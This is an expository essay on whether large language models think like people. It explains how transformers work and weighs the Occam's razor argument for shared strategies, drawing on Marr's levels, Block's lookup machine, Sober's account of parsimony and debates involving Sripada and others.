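# Whether large language models think like people, and the Occam's razor argument that they do

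## Large language models, human minds and the dispute over their similarity

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. Engineers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are products built around such models. LLMs produce text that reads much like human writing, and on many tasks their answers, including some wrong ones, resemble people's. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about why. Some think that LLMs have learned strategies like those of the human mind, where a strategy is the procedure for getting from input to output, whether a brain or a computer carries it out. Others think that LLMs produce similar output using different strategies.

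Part of the case for similarity appeals to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. The argument is that people and LLMs behave alike over a wide range of tasks, and that one kind of mechanism explains both more simply than two kinds would. The conclusion is that LLMs probably use strategies like those of people, unless other evidence suggests otherwise.

### One sentence through a model

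In August 2026, Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, used the unfinished sentence "I like to have my coffee with sugar and" to explain LLMs on Mindscape, physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. Before the network does anything, software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number, so the network never receives the letters themselves. The software usually keeps a common word as one token and splits rarer ones, sometimes oddly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on as 359, 71 and 66291.

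Each number selects a vector, a list of numbers (thousands of them, in a large model) that training has shaped to carry information about the token. The sentence is now a row of vectors, and the rest of the work consists in revising them. Most LLMs do this with a transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, and a layer does not replace the vectors it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

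new vector = old vector + correction

The sum that builds up this way from the first layer to the last is the token's running representation, which engineers call the residual stream.

Some corrections need information from elsewhere in the sentence. The last token, "and", carries very little information about what comes next, while "coffee" and "sugar" carry a good deal. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer uses each token's vector to compute three more, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query, entry by entry, with the key of each token up to that point and adds up the products for each key. The sum is large when the query and key match well. The layer turns these sums into proportions that add up to one, blends the values in those proportions, and adds the result, after one more learned transformation, to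 the token's running representation. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Between the attention steps, feed-forward layers revise each token's vector separately. These layers hold most of the network's adjustable numbers.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at "and" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.6 for "cream", 0.2 for "milk" and almost 0 for "gravel". A separate routine picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) rightly insists on distinguishing the learned distribution from any particular sample. The same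 network can look dull or inventive depending on how its operators configure the sampling, so a psychologist who compares its answers with people's has to report the settings used.

The adjustable numbers, or weights, begin as random values. Training compares the network's prediction with the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose that token is "cream" and the network gave it a probability of 0.02. The error, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 3.9; at a probability of 0.6 it would be 0.5. An algorithm works out which direction of change in each of the billions of weights would have reduced the error, and moves each weight very slightly that way. It repeats this over a large part of the internet, without anyone writing in a rule about coffee.

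Keller and Eisenmann point out that the builders of LLMs understand the hardware, know the exact sequence of calculations and chose the training target, yet cannot tell from these what the trained network will be able to do, or how. For the same reason, calling an LLM "just next-token prediction" settles very little. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that describing an LLM as a next-token predictor, or as a lot of matrix multiplication, settles what goes on inside it. For example, to predict the token after "17 + 25 =" reliably, a network has to get the sum right somehow, but the description doesn't specify how.

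### Weights, prompts and written reasoning

This first stage, called pretraining, produces a network that continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Lin stresses that these later stages alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model. A present-day chat model is therefore no longer simply a predictor of internet text, and any resemblance to people could come from pretraining or from raters who rewarded it.

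Developers then freeze the weights, which store what the model learned in training. Sripada's examples are that Michael Jordan plays basketball and that Dallas is in Texas. The prompt and the rest of the conversation hold information specific to that conversation, which the model can use only while the conversation lasts. Some products also save notes outside the model and paste them into later prompts. This can look like learning to the user, but the weights have not changed.

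Models can still pick up new tasks after their weights are frozen. After the words "Marie Curie is", a likely continuation concerns radium. If the prompt begins with "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian", the model gives a nationality instead. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The examples change only the activations, the temporary values in the network as it processes the prompt. Some researchers model the process as approximate Bayesian inference about which task the prompt poses, and others as a small learning algorithm that runs inside the activations. Sripada reports both accounts without choosing between them.

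A model can also work out an answer by writing intermediate steps. Sripada borrows a puzzle from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which asks how many sisters Martin has if his sister Julia has two sisters. He says a model that must answer immediately will very likely answer "two". If it first writes that Julia is a girl, and that she and her two sisters make three girls, it can reach the correct answer, three, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. At first users had to ask for it, but developers now train "reasoning" models to produce it before they respond.

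### What cognitive scientists mean by cognition

Cognitive science emerged in the second half of the twentieth century around the idea that the mind processes information by forming and transforming internal states that stand for things. Cognition in this sense means the processes behind what a person perceives, remembers, says, infers and chooses. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) draws a fairly stable list of human cognitive processes from standard textbooks: perception, attention, memory, language, reasoning and problem solving, judgement and decision-making, and cognitive control. Cognitive control includes the ability to hold back a habitual response when the task demands another.

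Psychologists cannot observe mental processes directly, but they can infer them from errors, as in the Stroop task. A participant might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. *CogBattery* (2026), a comparison of people and language models on laboratory tasks, puts human accuracy at 97.6% when word and ink agree and 92.5% when they conflict. People gave the written word on 4.2% of the conflicting trials, which accounts for more than half of their errors there. This suggests that a practised process of reading competes with a less practised one of following the instruction. The language models, which received the task as text, fell from 92.6% to 55.5% and gave the written word on 37.6% of conflicting trials, though the gap with people was much smaller among models with 27 billion weights or more. The models may have the same conflict as people but weaker control over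 it, or a different process may produce the same kind of error. Error rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Timing helps researchers study how people process language. Sutton, in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, describes studies that record how long a reader's eyes rest on each word. Long pauses show where the reader has trouble, for instance in recovering the subject of a distant verb. Brain recordings give similar evidence. In 1980, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard had people read sentences such as one about a man who spreads his warm bread with socks, and the electrical activity at the scalp reflected their surprise within a few hundred milliseconds of "socks". An LLM performs about the same amount of computation for every token, so it does not hesitate in this way. But researchers with access to a model can read every number in it, change one, and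 watch what happens to the output, which no one can do with a living brain.

### Cognitive cousins or alien minds

In 2023 Max H, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, published *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*. He argues that a system can predict something well without working like the thing it predicts. Tide tables, for example, predict the sea but do not work like it. On this view, LLMs do not necessarily use human-like processes just because people wrote much of the text they learn to predict. Max H also argues that shared mistakes are weak evidence of similarity. There are many ways to get a thing wrong, and if a model and an inattentive person are about equally good at a task, or if the task has no clear right answer, their errors may look alike whatever produced them. He supports his case with thought experiments, including one about an LLM that aliens train on their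 own internet.

Sripada defends the opposite view. He describes a continuum from "alien intelligence", a stock of tricks for sounding human, to a "cognitive cousin", a system that shares the human mind's core principles of processing. He places LLMs closer to the cousin end. His main reason is that brains and LLMs both learn by predicting, and that much of what psychologists once thought was innate structure may develop from prediction. He points out that models, like people, do better with the first and last items of a list than with the middle, stumble over sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", and show something like the human split between quick habitual answers and slow deliberate ones. He also compares the transformer's design to production systems, an older family of psychological models. He told Carroll that he was deliberately emphasizing one side, as a teacher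 might with a class that has mostly heard the other.

A good test of the two views is LLMs' notorious miscounting of the r's in "strawberry". Carroll had taken this error as strong evidence that they do not think as people do. Sripada answers that models receive tokens and seldom deal in letters, so the mistake reflects their input and is very little evidence about how they process it. He seems to be right about this case. But if a difference in input can explain an error that people don't make, then a similarity in input, namely all that human text, might explain the errors that LLMs and people share. The shared errors on Sripada's list would then be somewhat weaker evidence that LLMs think like people.

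The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Max H limited his claim to the prediction of the next token or the next few, and excluded chain of thought. A reply in the comments, apparently his, describes chain of thought as a method that people use on LLMs rather than something that originates in them. That view was reasonable in 2023 but is much harder to maintain now that developers train models to reason in text, and Sripada treats chain of thought as one of the two mechanisms behind a model's version of deliberate thinking. Both men also distrust behaviour as evidence. In another comment that appears to be his, Max H doubted that any experiment could convince him if it compared errors without examining the mechanisms behind them. Sripada said that counting similarities in output would not achieve much.

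Writers outside this exchange also describe AI as alien. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki, who calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because it is formed by a process quite unlike biological cognition. An invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, used the phrase more mildly, for babies and animals as well as machines. It argued that systems which beat people on benchmarks still struggle in "unhumanlike ways" on real tasks, and recommended borrowing the experimental methods of researchers who study subjects that cannot explain themselves. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, worries about the reverse inference, in which people hear a machine talk as they do and conclude that they must think as it does. If similar output is weak evidence that a machine thinks like a person, it is equally weak evidence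 for this reverse conclusion.

The dispute is about whether LLMs work the way human minds do, for example whether they retrieve a word from a list by the same procedure as a person. Whether they have experiences is a separate question. Sripada and Carroll talked for well over an hour about how LLMs work before they turned to consciousness, on which Sripada admitted that he goes back and forth. The questions are connected, because a philosopher who thinks that experience depends only on how a system is organised will care whether an LLM's organisation is human-like. But researchers don't need a theory of consciousness to test whether an LLM's list memory works like a person's.

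Capability is also separate from similarity to human thinking. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but uses different steps. Earlier studies had reported that larger language models fit human reading behaviour worse than smaller ones do, which led some researchers to call the larger models implausible as models of the mind. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) took next-word probabilities from the larger models' inner layers instead of the final one. These matched human reading times and brain responses as well as the smaller models' predictions did, or better. How human-like a network appeared therefore depended on which layer they measured, even though its abilities stayed the same.

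## What it means for two systems to think alike

Someone who says that an LLM thinks like a person may mean that it gives the answers people give, makes the mistakes people make, or has inner workings that resemble ours. These claims need different evidence, and even in simple arithmetic one can be true while another is false.

### Two ways to sum the numbers from 1 to 100

Suppose Ann and Ben each have to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Ann adds 2 to 1, then adds 3 to the result, and so on for 99 additions. Ben notices that 1 and 100 make 101, that 2 and 99 do too, and that the list contains fifty such pairs. He multiplies 101 by 50, which amounts to using the formula n(n + 1)/2. Both answer 5,050, and nobody could tell from the answer who used which method.

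Timing Ann and Ben would help show which method each uses. If the list runs to 1,000, Ann needs 999 additions and takes about ten times as long. Ben still needs only one addition, one multiplication and one halving, with slightly longer numbers. They would also make different mistakes. On the original list to 100, Ann may skip 37 and get 5,013, or lose a ten when she carries and get 5,040, while Ben may forget to halve and get 10,100. Errors and times are better evidence of method than correct answers are, because every correct method gives the same answer, but methods differ in how long they take and where they can go wrong.

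Errors and timing still don't settle the matter. Ann would get 4,950 if she stopped at 99, and Ben would get the same wrong answer if he misremembered his formula as n(n − 1)/2. Timing can be ambiguous too. A machine with enough adders could add the hundred numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. Doubling the list would add only one round, so the machine's times would look much more like Ben's than Ann's, even though it only adds. Someone who had memorised 5,050 would be faster than all of them, but that answer would be wrong for a list that ended at 87.

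### Marr's levels and five kinds of similarity

The usual framework for these distinctions comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which illustrates it with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the register does and why. It adds, because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, rearranging the goods or paying for them in two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it applies to them. The hardware level concerns the wires and transistors that carry out the steps.

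Marr treated representation as a choice in its own right because it affects what is easy to do. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. It is easy to spot a power of ten in Arabic notation and a power of two in binary, while Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward. Two systems may also represent numbers in the same way and then do different things with them, as Ann and Ben presumably do. That gives five kinds of similarity:

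| What two systems may share | Evidence that bears on it | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers and choices | Computational, in part |
| Errors and timing | Patterns of mistakes; which problems take longer | Indirect evidence about the algorithm |
| Representations | Which items they confuse; recordings of internal states | Algorithmic |
| Strategy | All of the above, plus the effects of changing internal states | Algorithmic |
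| Physical implementation | Anatomy, or the design of a chip | Hardware |

Two systems can give the same outputs in many cases while solving different problems, so matching outputs are only part of a match at the computational level. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), who apply Marr's scheme to LLMs in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from a model's training target, which is what engineers know best about it. A network that has learned to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is a common one, even on tasks where that should make no difference. They report that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. Someone who had tested GPT-4 only on lists of 30 would have concluded that it could count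 reliably. These figures don't show how well current models count.

### What errors and timing can establish

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strongly equivalent systems also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. As Dawson (2022) explains in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, psychologists want theories that are strongly equivalent to people, so they study the side effects of mental processing, such as delays and mistakes.

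In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg asked people to hold a short list in memory and then say, as fast as they could, whether a given item was on it. If people search the list in order and stop when they find the item, they will check about half the list on average before a "yes" and all of it before a "no". Each extra item on the list should then slow "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers. If they always search to the end, each extra item should slow both equally. Sternberg found equal slowing and concluded that people search the whole list even after finding the item. Few people would have guessed this from introspection, and he could not have learned it from whether their answers were correct.

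Mistakes can also provide evidence about representations. People who have just read a list of words tend to confuse the ones that sound alike, which suggests that short-term memory stores something like sound. Marr used failures to test his algorithms for how the brain combines the images from two eyes. His first and second algorithms solved the same problem, but experiments on human vision convinced him that only the second was roughly the one the brain uses.

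These inferences depend on which rival explanations the researcher has thought of. A process that checks every item at once, but divides a fixed capacity among them, could also slow down steadily as Sternberg's lists grow. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and argues that such evidence cannot decide between computational models unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. This seems too strong, since we could tell Ann's method from Ben's by timing them, without a brain scan. But we could do so only because we assumed that there were just two methods they could be using.

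Neural networks have also made this a problem for the study of people. Some patterns in human behaviour had seemed to show that the mind manipulates symbols by rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks undermine much of this evidence because they show similar patterns. This could mean that people work like neural networks, or that behaviour reveals less about strategy than psychologists had hoped, and the behaviour alone doesn't favour either conclusion.

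The same dispute has arisen over Centaur, an LLM trained to predict human choices. Its makers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that a model trained to match human choices will match them, and that many different mechanisms could do so. They report that on one decision task, other language models fit human choices nearly as well without such training, given only information about how the task worked. This makes Centaur's fit much weaker evidence that it uses the same strategy as people, though it doesn't show that the strategies differ.

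### A machine that only looks things up

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. In Block's example, programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth. The machine could chat sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

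No one could build this machine. Block considered an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, there would be 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Stuart Shieber examined the physical limits in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). A given volume of space can hold only so much information, and signals take time to cross it, so a bigger table is slower. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he concluded that a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

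Block answered this kind of objection by saying that the machine need only be logically possible. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and he seems right that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But the dispute about LLMs is about what explains the behaviour of machines that exist, so Shieber's point matters more here. An LLM cannot have stored a reply to every possible conversation, so it must produce many of its replies by some more compact procedure, which may or may not be the one people use.

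A system could still rely partly on lookup, and Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest table with a set of conversational tricks. For small problems, a table is practical. The blogger julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, compares two ways to multiply one-digit numbers. A circuit of about 1,500 transistors works out the answer, while a memory of about 3,000 transistors stores all hundred answers. Either would fit in a pocket calculator. People also look things up. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues propose that we answer sums such as 4 + 2 by deciding which number is larger and then retrieving the total from memory. So evidence that a model had memorised some answers would not by itself show that it works differently from us.

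Block also thought that some differences in process do not count against intelligence. He imagined Martians who contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason.

### Material, learning and character

Different materials can carry out the same strategy, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Marr's example is that a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying digits, may be using the same algorithm as a cash register. He also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose. Running on silicon therefore does not settle whether LLMs share our strategies. The material does affect which strategies suit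 a system. Marr noted that the brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, so methods that do many things at once are better suited to the brain.

How a system learned is also a separate matter from how it works now. Ben uses his formula in the same way whether he discovered it or copied it from a textbook, and two pupils from the same class may use different methods. LLMs learn very differently from children, which may make a shared strategy less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) joke that anyone who dismisses LLMs as next-token predictors should call people "just next-child producers", since evolution selected for reproduction.

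Comparing a chat model with a person also requires separating the network from the character it presents. Developers train the network to write as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant with a name, and users who find a chatbot human-like often have this character in mind. The same network can also write as a pirate or a sulking teenager. Block's machine produces the character of Aunt Bertha by searching through a list, so a character can be very human even when the process behind it is not. Conversely, a network that remembered and reasoned exactly as people do could play an emotionless ship's computer. A chatbot's warmth, or its insistence that it is only a machine, is therefore poor evidence about whether its network works like a mind. Its explanation of how it added two numbers is also text in the character's voice, so researchers have to examine the network's activations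 to learn how it adds.

### How alike, and like whom

Whether two systems use the same strategy depends on how finely we describe them. Ann and Ben share a strategy if we say only that both do arithmetic on whole numbers, but a fine enough description distinguishes Ann's method from that of a neighbour who adds the same list but rearranges it to make round numbers. Pylyshyn, whom Da Pelo and colleagues quote, pointed out that both extremes are useless. If we place no restrictions on a model of the mind, any machine with the right outputs counts, and if we impose every possible restriction, only a whole human being does. The number of levels of description is also a choice. Marr (1976) counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, splits his hardware level into three.

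The answer also depends on which people we compare the model with. A young child may add on her fingers, while an adult remembers the easy sums. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne gave adults lists of numbers to add in their heads and classified the steps by how they relate to round totals. A mathematician summing the numbers from 1 to 100 would probably use Ben's formula, and a model that did the same would be like the mathematician but not the child.

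It is therefore best to ask about one task at a time. The shared-strategy hypothesis is that, on a given task, the model and people use the same kind of strategy. The different-strategy hypothesis is that the model produces human-like output using a different kind of strategy. How broadly to define a "kind" is partly a choice, but the variation among people offers a reasonable standard. A model's strategy should count as the same kind if it differs from people's strategies no more than theirs differ from one another.

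## The Occam's razor argument and the meanings of simplicity

On many tasks, the behaviour of people and LLMs fits both the shared-strategy hypothesis and the different-strategy hypothesis. According to the Occam's razor argument, we should then prefer the simpler one. But "simpler" has several meanings, and they don't always favour the same hypothesis.

### Who has argued for similarity

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for rented computing power, disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Most of the dispute concerns the efficiency of brains and chips, but Cannell also rejects the idea that AI minds will be alien. He claims his theory of the brain correctly predicted "anthropomorphic cognition" in LLMs, including many of our biases, quirks and limitations. He argues that text encodes its writers'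 thoughts, so a network that learns from the internet partly copies human minds. He also thinks physics allows only a narrow range of efficient designs, which would push brains and artificial networks towards the same internal representations.

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* raised the same objection as Max H, that a model can mimic human errors without the kind of thinking that produced them. Another critic of Cannell's view argued that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data with the same objective and still work nothing like a brain. Cannell answered that such a machine would end up recreating actual human brains inside its model of the world. The critic thought this supported the objection, since people don't understand one another by simulating each other exactly.

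In 2024, a LessWrong user asked *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* The user wanted evidence for the opposite view, that LLMs reason very differently from us despite their human-like output. A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a popular meme compares an LLM to one behind a friendly mask. The replies contained more suggestions than evidence. One person suspected that LLMs' mistakes in adding long numbers look unlike those of a human at any age, and another attributed much of the problem to how tokens split up digits. One reply imagined that Earth had several intelligent species with different kinds of mind. An LLM could presumably learn to write like all of them, but it could be identical to a member of at most one.

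Sripada comes closer to an argument from shared errors in his conversation with Carroll, *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). He says that when LLMs and people share patterns nobody would have guessed, this points to similar mechanisms, especially where psychologists already know something about the human mechanism. One of his examples is visual search. A green L among red L's stands out at once. If there are green T's as well, people have to check the items one by one, which takes longer the more items there are. Sripada reports that image-processing models show the same effect.

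Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024) describes a similar inference by Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton. In 2020, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues found that people's probability estimates depart systematically from the correct answers. Psychologists had suggested that people unknowingly adjust their estimates to fit their past experience. Researchers then found the same departures in LLMs, which Griffiths says lack the relevant experience. He took this as a sign of "some kind of universality across intelligent systems", and as a reason to look for a better explanation of the human data.

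### The four premises

The following reconstruction of the argument joins steps that these writers take separately and makes the appeal to simplicity explicit.

1. LLMs match people in what they get right and in their incidental errors.
2. Shared strategies explain this with one kind of mechanism. Different strategies require a second kind, and also a reason why the outputs coincide.
3. The design of neural networks borrows from the brain, and LLMs and people learn under similar pressures, so shared strategies are plausible even before anyone compares behaviour.
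4. Other things equal, the simpler hypothesis is more probable.

Therefore, LLMs and people probably share strategies.

An incidental error is one that the task itself does not explain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the example of the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller LLMs often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues use the case only to show that an odd failure doesn't prove that a model lacks a human ability. They say they are not claiming that LLMs work much like human minds inside.

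It can be hard to tell which LLM errors people would also make. Carroll gave Sripada an example he thought no person would get wrong, in which someone who wants to wash their car is 500 feet from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. LLMs recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Sripada admitted that he had been about to recommend walking too.

### Fewer kinds of cause

One of Isaac Newton's rules of reasoning in the *Principia* is to assign the same causes to the same natural effects as far as possible. The rule works well for one of his examples, breathing in people and in animals, but fails for another, the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the Sun. A fire shines because its fuel combines with oxygen, while the Sun shines because hydrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody in Newton's time had the evidence to show that the causes were different.

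In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) call this sense of simplicity parsimony by components, where the simpler model has fewer meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms. They warn that it is often unclear what counts as a part. The fire and the Sun do share a cause if we describe them coarsely enough, since both are hot matter that glows. "A network that learned by prediction" might describe both a brain and an LLM, but two such networks could still use different procedures to add numbers. The number of kinds of cause therefore depends on how finely we describe the causes, just as the comparison of Ann's and Ben's methods depended on how finely we described the methods.

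The second premise also includes the claim that different strategies need an extra explanation of why the outputs coincide. One candidate is that LLMs learned from human text, which adds no new assumption because everyone agrees that it happened. Shared strategies need some explaining too, since evolution and childhood would have to lead to the same procedure as the adjustment of weights on a computer.

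A single explanation can also be more complicated than the two it replaces. In *Ockham's Razor*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2026) illustrates this with experiments in which a person takes food away if they see or hear a chimpanzee reach for it. The chimpanzees learn to reach in ways the person cannot see. They may form beliefs about what the person sees, or only learn how to respond to the person's behaviour. Mind-reading would explain many such experiments at once, while the alternative needs a new explanation for each. But the alternative relies only on an ability that everyone already grants to chimpanzees, so each side can claim the simpler hypothesis. The same could happen with LLMs if a human-like strategy for some task were more complicated than the few shortcuts that would produce the same answers.

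Some critics of LLMs use parsimony against the similarity view. They say that training explains an LLM's behaviour, so there is no need to credit it with reasoning or beliefs. This resembles Lloyd Morgan's canon, the principle that psychologists should not credit an animal with higher faculties if lower ones explain its behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only if all else is equal, and here it may not be. Saying that a model predicts the next token can "explain" any output after the fact, but it doesn't help us predict a particular one. If we say instead that a model can keep track of what others believe, we can predict that it will pass other tests of that ability, and then check.

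Sober distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. Suppose that training on human text is enough to explain a model's answers on some task. The razor of silence is then a reason to leave out the claim that the model uses a human strategy, while the razor of denial is a reason to conclude that it doesn't. John Stuart Mill's version, that there is no point in citing both A and B when A is enough, supports only the razor of silence. An argument that LLMs *do* share our strategies also needs more than the razor of silence, because it makes a positive claim about what happens inside the model.

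Preferring the explanation with fewer kinds of cause therefore supports the shared-strategy hypothesis only where different strategies would leave the match between models and people unexplained and the shared strategy is no more complicated than its rivals. On tasks that people write about a great deal, human text already offers an explanation of the match, so this kind of simplicity gives the hypothesis little support.

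### Common causes and likelihood

Scientists often infer a common cause when two events are correlated. Sober accepts many of these inferences but thinks the ones that work depend on assumptions about the particular case, not on simplicity itself. He compares the likelihoods of the hypotheses, where a hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

Suppose that two pupils both write that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067, a year too late. They may have used the same textbook, or each may have used a different one. Let *c* be the probability that a textbook contains this misprint, *p* the probability that a pupil writes 1067 after reading it, and *q* the probability that a pupil writes 1067 otherwise. The probability that both pupils write 1067 is then:

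- with one shared book: *cp*² + (1 − *c*)*q*²
- with two separate books: (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*)²

The first expression is larger than the second by *c*(1 − *c*)(*p* − *q*)². If, for example, *c* is 0.1, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.05, the probability of the match is about 0.066 with a shared book and about 0.016 with separate books, so the match favours the shared book by a factor of about four. The advantage disappears if *p* equals *q*, that is, if the book makes no difference to what the pupils write.

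This result depends on assuming that the pupils do not copy from each other and that the shared book is as likely as any other to contain the misprint. If the shared book came from an unusually careful publisher, the hypothesis of separate books could have the higher likelihood. This is the sort of factual assumption Sober has in mind.

LLMs and people certainly have a common cause of this kind, since people write down their thoughts, including their mistakes, and the models learn from that writing. But a common cause, which is one thing with two effects, is different from a shared strategy, which is the same kind of procedure used in two places. Two pupils can learn from the same book and work in different ways, or work in the same way without ever having met. Sober similarly separates whether there is a common cause from what that cause is. At around eighteen months, children begin to sort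 objects into categories and to seek names for everything. This suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is a new way of representing the world. When a model and a person make the same error, the common cause may be only a shared body of text.

The likelihood comparison favours a shared strategy if the match is more probable with one than without. The best evidence would therefore be a human-like error that training on human text doesn't make probable. A commenter on Cannell's post looked for one by having an OpenAI model predict the output of Python code. Most such output in the training data presumably came from real computers, so training should have pushed the model towards correct answers. After the values 3 and 5 were swapped, the model had to divide the first by the second. It answered 1.0 instead of about 1.67, and the commenter thought an inattentive person might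 do the same. Someone else replied that a person who had forgotten the swap would more naturally say 0.6, which is 3 divided by 5. The test was a good idea, but the model's error was not clearly a human one.

### The penalty for flexible hypotheses

Dubova and colleagues also describe parsimony by constraints, under which a model is simpler if it could fit fewer patterns of data. Bayesian statisticians don't need an extra rule to favour such models, because the penalty for flexibility follows from probabilities adding up to one. A hypothesis that allows almost anything to happen can't make any particular outcome very probable.

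Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one of which is a typical human mistake. If the model uses the human strategy, the mistake might have a probability of 0.6. If we know only that the model uses some other strategy, we might give each answer a probability of 0.1. If the model makes the human mistake, the evidence favours a shared strategy by a factor of six. This seems to me the most defensible form of the Occam's razor argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste for simple theories.

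That factor of six depends on how vague the rival hypothesis is. The imitation hypothesis, that a model shows a human pattern because its training text records the pattern, is specific. Where people have written the mistake down often enough, imitation would make the model about as likely to repeat it as a shared strategy would, so the shared-strategy hypothesis loses some or all of its advantage.

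The shared-strategy hypothesis can also become flexible if its supporters explain away every mismatch. An excuse invented for a single failure, with no other testable consequences, would make the hypothesis harder to refute and so reduce the support it gets from successes. Sripada's explanation of the "strawberry" error avoids this problem, because engineers already knew about tokens and because the explanation can be tested by checking whether a model counts letters better when each letter is a separate token. Cannell's claim to have predicted human-like biases in advance matters for the same reason, since a prediction made beforehand can't be adjusted to fit the results. But anyone who expected LLMs to imitate their training text could have made the same prediction.

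Flexibility has the opposite effect before the evidence comes in. In 1921, the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities, meaning their probabilities before anyone sees the data. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, "the points lie on a straight line" can't be more probable than "the points lie on a straight line or a simple curve", because the second claim is true whenever the first is. Similarly, "the model uses some other strategy" covers far more possible strategies than "the model uses the human kind". This is a reason to start with a fairly low probability for sharing, unless the third premise gives good reason to raise it.

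### When simplicity helps science

Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony is useful in some circumstances and harmful in others. A simple assumption helps when background knowledge supports it. In their example, it makes sense to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect, if most such drugs have none. It makes less sense to assume that aspirin has no side effects, because we know that it acts on the body in several ways.

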